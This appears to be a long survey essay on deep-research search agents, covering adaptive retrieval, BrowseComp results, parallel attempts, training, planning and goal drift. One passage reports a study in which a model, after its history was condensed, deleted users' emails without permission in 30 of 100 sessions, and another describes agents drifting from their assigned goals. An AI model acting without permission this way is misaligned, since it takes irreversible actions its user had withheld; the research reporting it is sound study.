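Suppose a collection has 1,000 pages and each page links to one other page. The question gives the starting page, and the answer is on the page three links away. The question doesn't indicate where the links go. An adaptive reader opens the starting page and follows the three links, reading four pages in total.

A reader who has to write the reading list in advance is much worse off. Any page left off the list might be the one with the answer, so only a list of practically all 1,000 pages guarantees success. If the list has the starting page and 499 others chosen at random, the chance that it includes the three other pages in the chain is

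499/999 × 498/998 × 497/997 ≈ 0.12.

With 100 pages on the list, the chance falls to about one in a thousand. With four pages, which is all the adaptive reader needs, the chance is about one in 166 million. Opening 50 pages at a time hardly helps either, because the reader still has to read each page in the chain to learn the name of the next.

A search engine can make it unnecessary to follow the chain step by step. One query may find the answer if the answer page contains unusual words from the question, or if somebody has written an article that describes the whole chain. Huawei Cloud's post-training team ran into this problem in *SearchArt* (2026) when making practice questions for search agents. The team built questions from webs of linked facts and found that even a complicated web could give an easy question when a few pages held most of the evidence. It therefore favoured questions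 whose evidence was scattered across many sources, and started from obscure people and things that a model was unlikely to remember.

A real question behaves like the linked pages if a later search needs a name or term that the question doesn't contain, no single page gives the whole chain, and the model doesn't already know it. Tracing a disputed statistic to its origin is often like this, because each report cites an earlier one. Finding the current owner of a firm that has changed hands several times is often like this too.

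Anyone can write the three searches needed to compare chief executives' pay at Google, Meta and Apple before seeing any results. This example comes from *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark that Perplexity, a search company, built from requests to its own deep research product. DRACO sorts its tasks into ten categories, such as finance, law and shopping, and only one, "Needle in a Haystack", consists of hunting for something hidden. Graders check each report against an average of 39 criteria. Such reports need many facts, but most of the searches for them may not depend on one another. Some will, such as when an odd figure in one company's accounts leads the researcher to a court filing.

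### BrowseComp scores since 2025

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but short and easy to check against a reference answer. In one question, the system has to identify a video game from 1992 without being told the name of its series. The clues are that the first game in the series appeared in a well-known record book, the third inspired a later sequel and the fifth was the first with a Chinese dub. A search for any one of these clues may turn up many games. Once the system has a candidate, it can check the other clues by searching for that game by name, which it couldn't have done at the start.

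In November 2025, according to Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, OpenAI's deep research scored 51.5% and its ChatGPT agent scored 68.9%. Ten months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement listed that model at 91.5%, Claude Opus 5 at 90.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 90.4%. Teams of agents have scored slightly higher, with R&D World (2026) listing Claude Mythos 5 at 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as a team. All of these systems search adaptively, so the rise in scores shows how much adaptive search has improved, but not how much the results depend on adapting.

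OpenRouter's *BrowseComp* results from 2026 are more useful for that purpose. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, kept the model fixed and varied how many turns it could take. The scores below are for three models using Perplexity's search engine, with the average cost per question in brackets.

| Model | 1 turn | 5 turns | 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 35.8% ($0.14) | 66.5% ($0.51) | 89.0% ($0.99) |
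| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.3% ($0.20) | 65.2% ($0.29) | 82.4% ($0.50) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.7% ($0.017) | 57.0% ($0.037) | 74.0% ($0.099) |

The gains are large, but they don't all come from adaptation. A model with more turns can also send more searches, including ones it could have written at the start. The one-turn scores may also be too low because a model can run out of turns before it answers. In one run that OpenRouter published, the model used its only turn on two broad searches and gave no answer, which counts as a failure. It might have guessed the correct answer, the comic-book hero Plastic Man.

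OpenRouter also tested retrieval-augmented generation, using the question itself as the only search query. Claude Opus 5 answered 11% or 12% of the questions correctly, depending on the search engine. These runs cost $0.42 to $0.44 a question, not much less than the five-turn runs that scored 66.5%, and took three minutes or more, which was longer than the 25-turn runs. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the model worked at medium effort in the single-search runs and at high effort in the others. Higher effort might have helped it use the results better, but it would still have been limited to one search.

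### Separating the search engine from the model

On the live web, a system may score better only because its search engine is better. Chen, Ma and colleagues removed this uncertainty in *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) by giving every system the same 100,195 documents. They had OpenAI's o3 look for pages that supported each BrowseComp answer, and 14 student annotators spent more than 400 hours checking the evidence and filling gaps. They kept 830 questions, with an average of about six supporting documents each. To make the search hard, they split each question into simpler queries, ran those through Google, and added misleading pages from the results.

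Some of what looks like skill at research is due to the retriever, the program that finds documents for a query. When BM25, an older method that matches words, was replaced with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural network that compares meanings, GPT-5's score rose from 55.9% to 70.1% and GPT-4.1's from 14.6% to 35.4%. Both models also sent slightly fewer searches.

The model mattered at least as much. With the Qwen retriever, GPT-5 averaged 22 searches a question, GPT-4.1 about nine, and the smaller open model Qwen3-32B fewer than one. Qwen3-32B answered only 10.4% of the questions correctly. When Chen and colleagues gave it all the supporting documents, it answered 83.3% correctly, compared with 93.5% for GPT-4.1. The gap between these two models was 25 points when they had to search and 10 when they were given the documents, so most of Qwen3-32B's disadvantage was in finding the evidence rather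 than understanding it.

The fixed collection also allows a comparison between one search and many searches that together return about the same number of documents. Each search returned five results, so GPT-5's 22 searches with the Qwen retriever returned at most 109 documents, which included 79% of the supporting evidence. When the researchers used the full question as a single query, the top 100 results included 48% of the evidence and the top 1,000 included 77%. The difference was much larger with BM25, where GPT-5's searches found 62% of the evidence and the single query's top 100 results included 5%.

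This is good evidence against relying on one query, but weaker evidence for choosing each query based on earlier results. GPT-5 sent many different queries, and a fixed list of 22 well-varied ones might have found much of the same evidence. Testing whether adaptation helped beyond variety would require having GPT-5 write all 22 queries before seeing any results.

GPT-4.1 needed no search loop in the test where it was given the documents, so a perfect retriever would in principle make the loop unnecessary. But to find a page at the end of a chain of links, a retriever would usually have to follow the links itself, unless somebody had already followed them and stored the result. If the retriever did follow them, the model would still depend on a loop, one running inside the search engine.

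### Many independent attempts

A developer can run a model many times on the same question instead of making one run longer. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) tested both approaches on a random sample of 100 BrowseComp questions. The open model GLM-4.5 answered 16% of them correctly in one attempt, and 67% correctly at least once in 32 attempts.

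That is a large gain, but it is less than simple arithmetic would predict. If every attempt at every question had an independent 16% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be

1 − 0.84³² ≈ 0.996.

The shortfall suggests that the attempts tended to fail on the same questions. A third of the questions defeated all 32 attempts.

Finding the correct answer in one of several attempts is also of little use unless the system can identify it. In 16 attempts per question, K2, another open model, found the right answer at least once for about 34% of the questions, but a majority vote among its answers was right for only about 12%. Zeng and colleagues did better by having the same model check candidate answers with the same search tools. GLM-4.5 needed about 75 tool calls to find an answer and only 18 to check one. Raising the number of attempts from 8 to 32 improved the majority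 vote's score from 35.7% to 40.8% and took about 560 more tool calls. Checking the original eight answers took about 100 calls and raised the score to 45%.

Those checks are themselves adaptive searches, since the checker can't search for a video game by name until an earlier attempt has proposed it. So the most efficient way to use independent attempts still involves some adaptive choice. Checking also works only when someone can verify the answer. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) gives forecasts of future events as a case where this fails. The paper also objects that separate attempts are compared too late, after each has settled on a path, and recommends comparing the directions while they are all still open.

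Searching for longer helps only up to a point. When Zeng and colleagues told GLM-4.5 to keep searching after its first answer, its score rose from 19% to 27%, but further extensions helped less and eventually did harm. One cause is that a long history fills up the space a model has for text. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), which presents a large open model of the same name, describes a method called Discard-all that deletes the history when that space is nearly full and lets the model carry on. With this method the model scored 67.6% on BrowseComp, about as well as it did with separate attempts, and took far fewer steps. Steel.dev, which collects published scores, lists another open model, Qwen3.5, at 78.6% with the same strategy and 69.0% with one that condenses the history.

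This counts against the idea that a good search depends on everything that came before it. A run that discards its history is much like several shorter attempts in a row. Part of the benefit of a long run may come from these fresh starts, and part from adapting within the shorter stretches between them.

Evidence from outside web search supports mixing the two approaches. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared ways of organizing 100 agents, all running a 27-billion-parameter model, on long tasks such as writing formal proofs and fast code for graphics chips. Separate teams of ten collaborating agents beat 100 agents working alone on 10 of 12 tasks, and beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the two were compared. Collaboration raised the average quality of an attempt, and having several teams gave more chances of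 an unusually good one. However, a program could score every attempt on these tasks, which is seldom possible for a research report.

### How training produces a search policy

Most of the strongest systems learn when to search and what to search for, although a developer could write rules for this instead. WebGPT first learned from people's browsing. Newer systems often start similarly, by imitating recorded searches that reached a correct answer, and then improve through reinforcement learning.

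Zhang and colleagues' CHART experiments use a common method called group-relative policy optimization. The model makes 16 attempts at a question, each with its own searches. Another model grades each final answer as 1 for correct or 0 for wrong, and there is a small bonus for using the right format. Leaving the bonus aside, the training program compares each attempt's reward rᵢ with the group's average r̄ and divides by the standard deviation s:

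Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s.

If four of the 16 attempts are correct, r̄ is 0.25 and s is 0.43. Each correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The program adjusts the model to make the choices in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. Over thousands of questions, the kinds of choices that often lead to correct answers become more common, even though nobody has labelled any single search as good or bad.

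When all 16 attempts at a question succeed or all fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing about how to search. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained only on questions that the original model answered correctly sometimes, but no more than 60% of the time.

Rewarding only the final answer can also teach a model to stop searching. *Can David Beat Goliath?* (2026) reports that the published log of one large training run ended with no valid searches. This is probably because a weak model often gains nothing from searching, so it does just as well answering from memory. The paper's own method first shows the model expert searches, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 3.1 searches per question. *Think Before You Retrieve* (2025) instead rewards small models for what they retrieve at each turn.

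Results from these methods vary widely. In *CAFE* (2026), imitation and reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 4.4% to 7.7% on BrowseComp-Plus. Huawei's 27-billion-parameter SearchArt model reached 63.5%. The two started from different models and trained on different questions, so the gap can't be credited to the training method alone.

A learned policy can also be narrow. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to send several searches at once under one set of instructions, and it did so in 91% of its turns. The rate fell to 45% under other instructions that still asked for batched searches, and to 2% under instructions that didn't mention them. The model could still search in batches, but whether it did depended on the scaffold's wording. Training with a changing set of instructions raised the rate to 89% on instructions the model had never seen.

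### Adaptive and one-shot retrieval at similar cost

The reward in the CHART experiments did not depend on batching, so the model must have learned to batch searches because it helped it answer correctly. To check this, Zhang and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on the same data and gave each a budget of 25 searches per question. One copy could send only one search per turn for up to 25 turns, while the other could send up to five per turn for five turns.

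On 150 questions, the model that searched in batches answered 51.3% correctly and the model that searched one query at a time answered 47.3%, a difference of six questions that could easily be chance. Waiting for each result before choosing the next search brought no visible benefit over searching in batches. The two models ran almost the same number of searches, 10.5 and 10.9 on average, but the batching model took 2.5 turns instead of 10.9 and read 60% less text.

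This doesn't show that a fixed list would have done as well, because the model could still react between batches. *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026) comes closer to testing that. A small trained model looked for the files in a software project that a bug report concerned, either submitting its answer after one batch of queries or continuing for several turns. It averaged 2.00 semantic searches with one batch and 2.06 with several turns, yet the extra turns improved its results. The model must have used most of those turns for something other than semantic search, so the two versions didn't do equal work overall. The single batch already beat a search that used the full bug report as its query, which suggests that part of an agent's advantage comes simply from writing better queries.

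Elsewhere, adaptive retrieval processes more text or takes more time, sometimes far more. In *AgenticRAG* (2026), it put a relevant document first 49.6% of the time by one standard measure, against 8.4% for a single search, but processed 2.6 times as much text. On questions about company accounts, it processed 7.8 times as much. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) reports that an adaptive search of a document collection took 107 seconds on average, compared with 0.67 seconds for ordinary retrieval.

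A developer with a fixed budget may do better with a cheap model that searches many times than with a strong model that searches once. In OpenRouter's tests on a sample of 100 BrowseComp questions, DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 77.0% with 25 turns, at under eight cents per question. Claude Opus 5 answered 35.8% with one turn, at 14 cents per question.

The case for adaptive choice is therefore strong on questions like BrowseComp's, even though no test has compared it with a fixed list of equally varied queries at exactly equal cost. Some hard questions can be answered without it, since a single search was enough for about one BrowseComp question in nine. The system also doesn't need to reconsider after every result or keep its whole history. A few rounds of searching, each informed by the one before, seem to provide much of the benefit. For a question like the comparison of executives' pay,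 where all the searches can be written at the start, even a few rounds may only add delay.

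## Making and revising a research plan

Someone who writes three searches to compare pay at three companies has made a small plan. Google's deep research product also starts with a plan, which it shows the user as a list of steps to revise or approve. It is hard to tell how much the plan improves the answer, because systems that plan also tend to divide the work among several model calls, search more and keep better notes.

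### Three designs and one request

Suppose a bus company asks how much it would save over ten years by replacing its 40 diesel buses with electric ones. The company is assuming that 40 electric buses can do the same work. Partway through the research, the system finds a trial in which electric buses lost so much range in winter that they couldn't finish the longest routes.

In a fixed pipeline, programmers decide the stages in advance: ask the model for subquestions, search for each one, summarise the results and write the report. A single model call produces the subquestions before the first search. They might cover purchase prices, fuel, electricity, maintenance and subsidies. The maintenance search finds the winter trial, which goes into the maintenance summary. The final report may mention the trial, but the system can't go back and add a subquestion about how many extra buses the company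 would need, so the estimate still assumes 40.

A system with an explicit plan also begins with a list the model wrote, but the scaffold stores the list and regularly prompts the model to revise it. After reading about the trial, the model can replace the question about the price of 40 buses with one about how many buses the winter timetable requires, and add a question about chargers along the routes. Fuel and subsidies stay on the list, so the system can still research them later.

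A trained policy without a separate plan records its subquestions only in the search history, as queries or as remarks in its reasoning. It can look into winter range as soon as the trial appears, but if it then doesn't research maintenance, the scaffold has no list that would reveal the gap.

Real systems mix these designs. *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* (Chen and Bao, 2026) distinguishes workflows, which follow a set pipeline, from agents, which choose each action based on what they have found. In its account, an agent can choose to revise its plan, just as it can choose to search, read, delegate or write. The plan is explicit, but the model's policy determines when to change it.

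### How one system revises its plan

*Deep Researcher with Sequential Plan Reflection and Candidates Crossover* (Prateek, 2026) describes a system that reconsiders its plan after every search. A planning agent first writes a list of research steps. A search agent reads the list and the record of earlier findings, then writes one query. The system requests the top five web results and discards any with a relevance score below 30%. Three copies of the model, set to different levels of randomness, each answer the query from the remaining results. The system merges their answers into one and adds it to the record.

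The planning agent then compares the plan with the record. It can add a step, reorder the steps, drop one that has become redundant, or leave the plan unchanged. Next it estimates what percentage of the research is complete. If the estimate is below 90%, the search agent writes another query. Once the estimate passes 90%, or the system runs out of attempts, another agent writes the whole report in one pass from the plan and the full record.

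In the bus company example, the system can use this loop to correct the assumption about 40 buses after each search. But the same model judges whether the plan needs changing and how complete the work is. If it overlooks the importance of the winter trial, it can complete 90% of a plan that answers the wrong question.

The system, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 46.21 on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 doctoral-level tasks. A judging model scores each report by comparing it with a reference report. Prateek's earlier system, which gave separate subtopics to agents that didn't share their findings, scored 34.72. Prateek credits the gain to working in sequence with a shared record. But the new system also merges three answers to each query, and the comparison doesn't include an otherwise identical version without plan revision.

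### Freezing the plan or removing it

Controlled comparisons are scarce. The closest is *DAGent* (Liu, Sun and Tan, 2026), which varies when a system commits to its plan and keeps the model and search tools the same. The plan is a graph of subtasks, with links showing which subtasks need the results of others. In the standard version, a coordinating model plans only the subtasks that can start immediately, labels each result as successful, uncertain or not found, and then plans the next batch. A second version writes a complete plan before searching and patches it later, and a third writes a complete plan and never changes it.

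All versions used Qwen3-32B with extended thinking switched off. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on BrowseComp-Plus, on GAIA, which tests general assistants, and on xbench-DeepSearch, a set of search questions in Chinese. The last column gives the average number of searches and page reads per BrowseComp-Plus question, where the researchers reported it.

| Design | BrowseComp-Plus | GAIA | xbench | Searches and reads |
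|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan grown in batches | 47.3 | 55.3 | 65.0 | 60.8 |
| Full plan, patched later | 42.0 | 50.5 | 61.0 | 82.3 |
| Full plan, never changed | 33.3 | 42.7 | 55.0 | not given |
| No plan, subtasks folded into summaries | 41.3 | 42.7 | 55.0 | not given |
| No plan, one long history | 31.3 | 39.8 | 58.0 | not given |

Over the 353 questions in the three sets, these percentages come to 193 correct answers for the plan grown in batches, 176 for the patched plan and 149 for the frozen one. Each version ran only once, so the 17-answer gap between the first two might be partly luck, though the plan grown in batches did better on all three sets. The gap between that plan and the frozen one is much harder to explain by chance.

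Committing early also took more computation. On BrowseComp-Plus, the patched version processed 1.68 million tokens (fragments of text) per question, against 1.20 million for the growing plan. It ran about 18 subtasks per question and left about seven unused in the final answer, while the growing plan ran about 12 and left about three unused. Early guesses were often unreliable, with the coordinating model rating 38% of the subtasks in the first batch as uncertain or not found across the three question sets.

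The two designs without a plan are separate systems, so comparing them with the others is less controlled. One keeps a single long history. The other lets the model branch off to work on a subtask, then folds that branch into a summary. The frozen plan did no better than the folding system on any of the three sets, so a plan that can't change may help no more than summarizing subtasks well.

Smaller models also do worse without planning. In *D²Plan* (2026), removing both the initial plan and its revision from a 3-billion-parameter model lowered its scores by 2.5 to 7.3 points on questions that need several linked facts. Both parts were removed together, so the result doesn't show which mattered.

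The best evidence on revision for long reports comes from *DecomposeR* (Hussain, Wu and Lu, 2026). They trained Qwen3-8B to write a plan, see the results of its first searches, revise the plan once and write a report. A version trained without the revision scored 35.1 instead of 41.8 on DeepResearch Bench, 36.7 instead of 42.0 on HealthBench (conversations about health), and 67.5 instead of 71.4 on ResearchQA-Mini (scholarly questions). The comparison doesn't include costs. During the revision step, the model also adds searches and picks up to four pages to read in full, so part of the gain may come from reading more.

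### Dividing the work and looking ahead

A plan usually divides a question into parts that separate model calls can handle and sets out later steps before the earlier ones have returned results. An editor who gives a reporter one assignment at a time divides the work without planning far ahead.

Of the three planned versions that Liu and colleagues tested, the most accurate looked ahead the least, never planning beyond the next batch of subtasks. Another of their ablations suggests that much of the benefit came from dividing the question into subtasks. Normally each subtask receives only short summaries from the subtasks it depends on. Removing this rule lowered the score on BrowseComp-Plus by 12.6 points, almost as much as the 14.0-point drop from freezing the plan. A model seems to search better when its prompt contains only what the current subtask needs.

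Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, compared more ways of planning, though on household, coding and web tasks instead of research. The household tasks take place in a text simulation called ALFWorld. SWE-bench Verified consists of faults to repair in real software, and WebArena of jobs to carry out on websites. These are the percentages of tasks completed by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, averaged over three runs:

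| Design | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 44.0 | 38.4 | 45.5 |
| Plan supplied as text | 48.0 | 36.0 | 47.2 |
| Software enforces a fixed plan | 55.6 | 37.2 | 37.2 |
| Software runs one step, then revises the plan | 63.3 | 39.5 | 38.9 |
| Coordinator gives subgoals to workers | 84.0 | 44.2 | 53.7 |
| Several plans tried, best result kept | 91.8 | 40.0 | 58.0 |

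On the coding and web tasks, an ordered list of steps made little difference or hurt performance, even when the model could revise it. Giving subgoals to separate workers helped on all three task sets. On a fourth set, Mind2Web, every design completed fewer than 6% of the tasks, and none beat the version without a plan.

Trying several plans also gives the system several attempts, which can help whether or not the plans are good. When Oota and colleagues gave the design with a coordinator and workers three retries on ALFWorld, it reached 96.3%, compared with 91.8% from trying several plans. A comparison that doesn't account for retries can therefore make gains from repetition look like gains from planning.

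Giving a model a plan as text barely changed its success rate overall. Across three models and four sets of tasks, the rate rose in six cases and fell in six, never by more than 4.4 points. One reason is that the models often didn't follow their plans. On three of the four sets, fewer than half of the runs carried out the planned steps in order, and on ALFWorld almost none did when the plan had more than seven steps. These rates are rough, since the program that measured them agreed only modestly with human annotators, who agreed no better with each other. Plans that a judging model rated highly were hardly more likely to succeed than plans it rated poorly.

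Dividing a question into parallel subquestions isn't enough by itself either. Hussain and colleagues trained one version of their system to send such subquestions and pass all the results straight to the final answer. It scored 34.2 on DeepResearch Bench and 57.8 on ResearchQA-Mini, about the same as the original Qwen3-8B with a search tool (34.4 and 57.0). On HealthBench it scored 31.5, well above the original model's 19.8 but well below the full system's 42.0.

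The full system has intermediate steps that combine evidence from several searches before the final answer. For the bus company, one such step would combine the winter range with the timetable to work out how many buses the company needs. A version that could group searches under headings, but couldn't combine the groups before the final answer, scored between the full system and the simplest version on all three benchmarks. The researchers had to drop part of the training reward for the simplest version, so its lower scores may be partly due to training.

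### Planning without a written plan

One objection to all these ablations is that deleting a plan from the scaffold doesn't stop the model from planning. OpenAI trained its deep research model to plan many steps, and a model can do that in the reasoning it writes between searches. The systems without a plan in Liu and colleagues' comparison also write reasoning between actions, even with extended thinking switched off, so they could still write a plan such as "find candidates first, then check the dates".

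Some evidence suggests that this kind of planning helps in moderation. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) trained agents to decide when to write a plan. On each task, planning at an intermediate frequency worked better than planning at every step or never. Excessive planning uses extra computation and can make an agent change course needlessly.

A model might also plan without writing anything. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) counts a model as planning only if it internally represents a later word and that representation causes it to produce the word. For example, to complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Of five Qwen-3 models, only those with at least 14 billion parameters consistently succeeded at simple tasks like this. So unwritten planning occurs and increases with scale, but choosing an article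 to fit the next word is much simpler than planning an investigation.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, looked for longer plans inside Qwen3-32B and a smaller model they trained themselves. They trained a small network to predict a model's final answer from its internal state at each point in its written reasoning. One task was to say whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. The predictions were barely better than chance until the model had counted the last digit, after which they were right more than 90% of the time. On easier questions, the internal state sometimes held a rough guess from the start, but not a precise plan.

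This makes a detailed hidden research plan unlikely in models of that size, but it doesn't rule out a vague one. A vague plan could be to find candidates and then check them, without specifying which candidate will turn out to be right. These results also don't establish what the much larger models of late 2026 do internally.

A model may still plan in its reasoning after researchers remove its written plan, so unchanged performance can't show that planning is unnecessary. A drop in performance does show that the written plan was useful, despite any planning the model did elsewhere. Such hidden planning is less of a problem for comparisons between frozen and revisable plans, because both versions begin with a written plan.

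### Stronger models and longer reports

Scaffolds that plan seem to help weaker models more. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) switched planning on and off for several models. Planning raised the weaker model's success rate and used more computation, while for the stronger models it mainly lowered costs. *FlowSearch* (2025) found that replacing an 8-billion-parameter planner with one of the same size trained for planning raised the GAIA score from 44.85 to 66.06. The same change at 32 billion parameters raised the score only from 64.81 to 70.91.

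The advantage hasn't disappeared, however. With GPT-5, Liu and colleagues' system scored 5.7 points higher on BrowseComp-Plus than the best of several large models, including GPT-5, running a plain search loop. That gap reflects the whole system, including its separate contexts and summaries, so planning may account for only part of it.

For long reports, a written plan also serves to make sure that nothing gets left out. *Don't Stop Early* (Choubey, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Salesforce system that prepares sales reports about potential customers. It outlines everything the report should cover before it starts searching, because material that is easy to find might otherwise pull the work away from the request, a form of goal drift. The system revises its research steps for a set number of rounds, then freezes the plan and completes whatever remains.

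In a test on ten customer accounts, the Salesforce system, using GPT-4.1, gave highly actionable answers to 82.09% of the questions its reports covered. Two open-source research systems, Open Deep Research and DeerFlow, reached 54.82% and 57.60% with the same model and search tools. The systems differ in many ways, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the outline. Ablations point to two other parts as key contributors: limiting which earlier results each step receives, and deciding in advance what evidence each step needs. The outline serves mainly as a checklist, which could help even if the system researched the sections in any order.

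A stronger model gained less from this system too. On DeepResearch Bench, Choubey and colleagues raised GPT-4.1's score from 29.31 to 47.02, but GPT-5.1's only from 51.51 to 53.40. GPT-5.1's reports scored higher for comprehensiveness and insight, but slightly lower for readability and following instructions.

A written plan isn't necessary for hard questions with short answers. Huawei's *SearchArt* model scored 70.06% on BrowseComp using a search loop with no separate planning stage. The same team added a planner and an outline for long reports, where the system has to research many sections and then combine them. The rest of the evidence also supports dividing a large question into parts, revising the list of parts as results come in, and combining the findings, but it gives little support to working out the whole sequence in advance. No one has tested whether a model could do equally well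 without any planning, even in its reasoning.

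## Keeping to the question and knowing when to stop

The outline in the Salesforce system kept easily found material from pulling a report away from the request. Systems without an outline can drift in the same way, because after a hundred searches nearly all the text in the model's prompt comes from web pages and only a sentence or two comes from the person who asked. The system also has to judge when it has enough evidence to answer. Persistence depends on this judgment and on keeping to the question, and a scaffold can handle much of both.

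### How a long run keeps its question

The simplest way to keep an agent on the user's question is to put the question at the top of the prompt every time the scaffold calls the model. When the history no longer fits in the prompt, the scaffold has to remove something. One option is DeepSeek-V3.2's Discard-all method, which *Jais 3* (2026) applies at 95,000 tokens in its search tests.

More often, the scaffold has the model condense its history into notes. In *RECAP* (2026), the scaffold tells the model to write a handover summary for another agent, covering progress, decisions, constraints and remaining steps. It then deletes the old history but keeps the exact original prompt, the notes, and the latest action and its result.

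A scaffold can also make the agent return to the original question at set points. Before answering, the system in *Explore Before Committing* checks each candidate answer against every condition in the question. If the evidence is insufficient, it lists the unresolved conditions and searches for evidence on them.

When a coordinating model hands out subtasks, each one covers part of the question. For the bus company, one worker might receive only "Find the winter range of electric buses". This subtask can omit the 40 buses and the ten years. But if the company runs double-deckers and the coordinator leaves that out, the worker may return an accurate figure for the wrong type of bus.

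None of these methods is certain to prevent goal drift. A question at the top of the prompt may have less influence as search results pile up below it. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that drift builds up through actions that each seem plausible, so a check at the end may find it only after most of the work is done. An agent can also pick up drift from another agent's notes. In the simulated stock trading of *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models kept to their assigned goal under pressure, but when they continued from the record of a weaker agent that had drifted, they often drifted too.

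### Conditions lost in condensed notes

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told a model to review an email inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told to. It deleted nothing before the scaffold condensed the history into notes. Afterwards, when a scripted user message prompted it to continue, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the instruction to wait was missing from the notes. Repeating the instruction in the next message reduced the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions to 13.

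The notes usually preserved the task but lost the conditions on how to do it. In research, a condition might be "use only trials published since 2020", and a report written without it answers a slightly different question. Wang and colleagues inserted conditions into records of long research runs and found that only 5.4% survived, averaged over several ways of condensing the records. Research runs are especially vulnerable because the user usually gives instructions once, at the start, and most of the summarizing models kept recent instructions better than early ones.

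Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found that such losses may barely affect a system's score. Their scaffold replaced the whole history, including the original task prompt, with the model's summary. In tasks where the model had to rebuild a program from scratch, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules against cheating, and the tenth omitted about two. Yet Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the scaffold condensed their histories often or rarely. The models could recover their progress by rereading their own files, but the rules were only in the prompt.

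GPT-5.3-Codex, however, did worse when the scaffold condensed its history early. On a test of reproducing machine-learning papers, it scored 0.38 with condensing at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 with condensing at 260,000 or later. These results come from only three papers, with two runs per paper in each setting.

To keep the user's conditions from being lost, Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and list the conditions separately, and the scaffold added this list to the notes. The list captured 95% of the conditions in research runs. On test questions with two possible answers, where guessing would be right half the time, compliance rose from 54% to 96%. Keeping the original prompt word for word, as *RECAP* does, should preserve conditions stated at the start, but not ones the user adds later.

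### Goal drift in finished reports

Yu and colleagues looked for drift in complete traces. They read a sample of traces to list the errors, then had GPT-5 label traces at scale. For long reports, they ran two systems on the 100 tasks of DeepResearch Bench. GPT-5 labeled 51 reports from Open Deep Research, which also ran on GPT-5, as having goal drift, and seven from Step Deep Research, which ran on Step-3.5-Flash.

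The label also covers reports that miss a formatting requirement or another important instruction, so it doesn't show that half of Open Deep Research's reports answered the wrong question. Open Deep Research still scored higher than the other system for overall quality, 0.536 against 0.480, perhaps partly because it invented less. GPT-5 found unsupported claims in 25 of its reports and in 80 of the other system's. The two systems used different models as well as different scaffolds, so the comparison can't show what caused the drift.

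A larger collection of failures suggests that losing the question is not these systems' main weakness. In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), the phone maker OPPO's AI agent team classified errors in about 1,000 reports. More than 39% of the errors arose in writing, often through invented content, and more than 32% in finding and checking evidence. The rest, less than 29%, were failures of reasoning, including misunderstood tasks and poor plans.

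### Stopping before the evidence is in

Some systems stop far too early. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which the model qwen3.7-max had to carry out a whole research project. After four turns and about 65 seconds, it presented a hypothesis, wrote that it was ready for the next instruction and stopped without having run any experiments.

Yu and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini and MiroThinker-30B, an open model trained for research, on short questions. Both models ran in the same scaffold, with tools for searching and reading pages. They answered 100 questions from each of three sets and 103 from GAIA. GPT-5 compared each trace with the correct answer and labelled the errors. A "premature stop" meant the model had answered before collecting all the evidence it needed.

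| Question set | GPT-5-mini: premature stops | GPT-5-mini: score | MiroThinker-30B: premature stops | MiroThinker-30B: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBench-DS | 75 | 41% | 1 | 73% |
| BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | 38 | 29% | 1 | 42% |
| GAIA | 41 | 56% | 12 | 63% |
| BrowseComp | 20 | 15% | 4 | 17% |

On XBench-DS, the model that kept going did far better. On BrowseComp it also kept going, but scored only two points higher. Poor queries were the most common error there for both models, with 41 cases for GPT-5-mini and 47 for MiroThinker-30B. Even if GPT-5-mini had kept searching and answered correctly in all 20 cases where it stopped too early, its score would not have risen above 35%. Persistence seems to matter most when a model's searches are good enough to find the answer eventually, and it may not help a model that keeps sending vague queries.

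The comparison can't prove this, because the two models differ in much more than persistence. MiroThinker-30B might also write better queries for XBench-DS or read pages more carefully. The labels are also uncertain, because a judge who knows the correct answer can easily conclude in hindsight that a run should have continued, even though the model may have had good reason to stop. GPT-5-mini answered 41 XBench-DS questions correctly, but only 25 of its runs had a label other than "premature stop", so at least 16 of the runs with that label gave the right answer.

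MiroThinker-30B's traces contain plenty of evidence that it persists through obstacles. On GAIA, the judge found a fault, such as using a search tool to open a page, in 72% of the model's steps, but the model answered 63% of the questions correctly.

### More persistence from the same model

A better test keeps the model fixed and makes it continue. Zeng and colleagues did this with two open models. GLM-4.5's score improved, and Qwen3's rose from 8% to 18% on BrowseComp over several rounds. Both models had therefore been stopping too early on some questions they could answer. Continuing also gave them more searches, so the gain reflects both persistence and extra computation.

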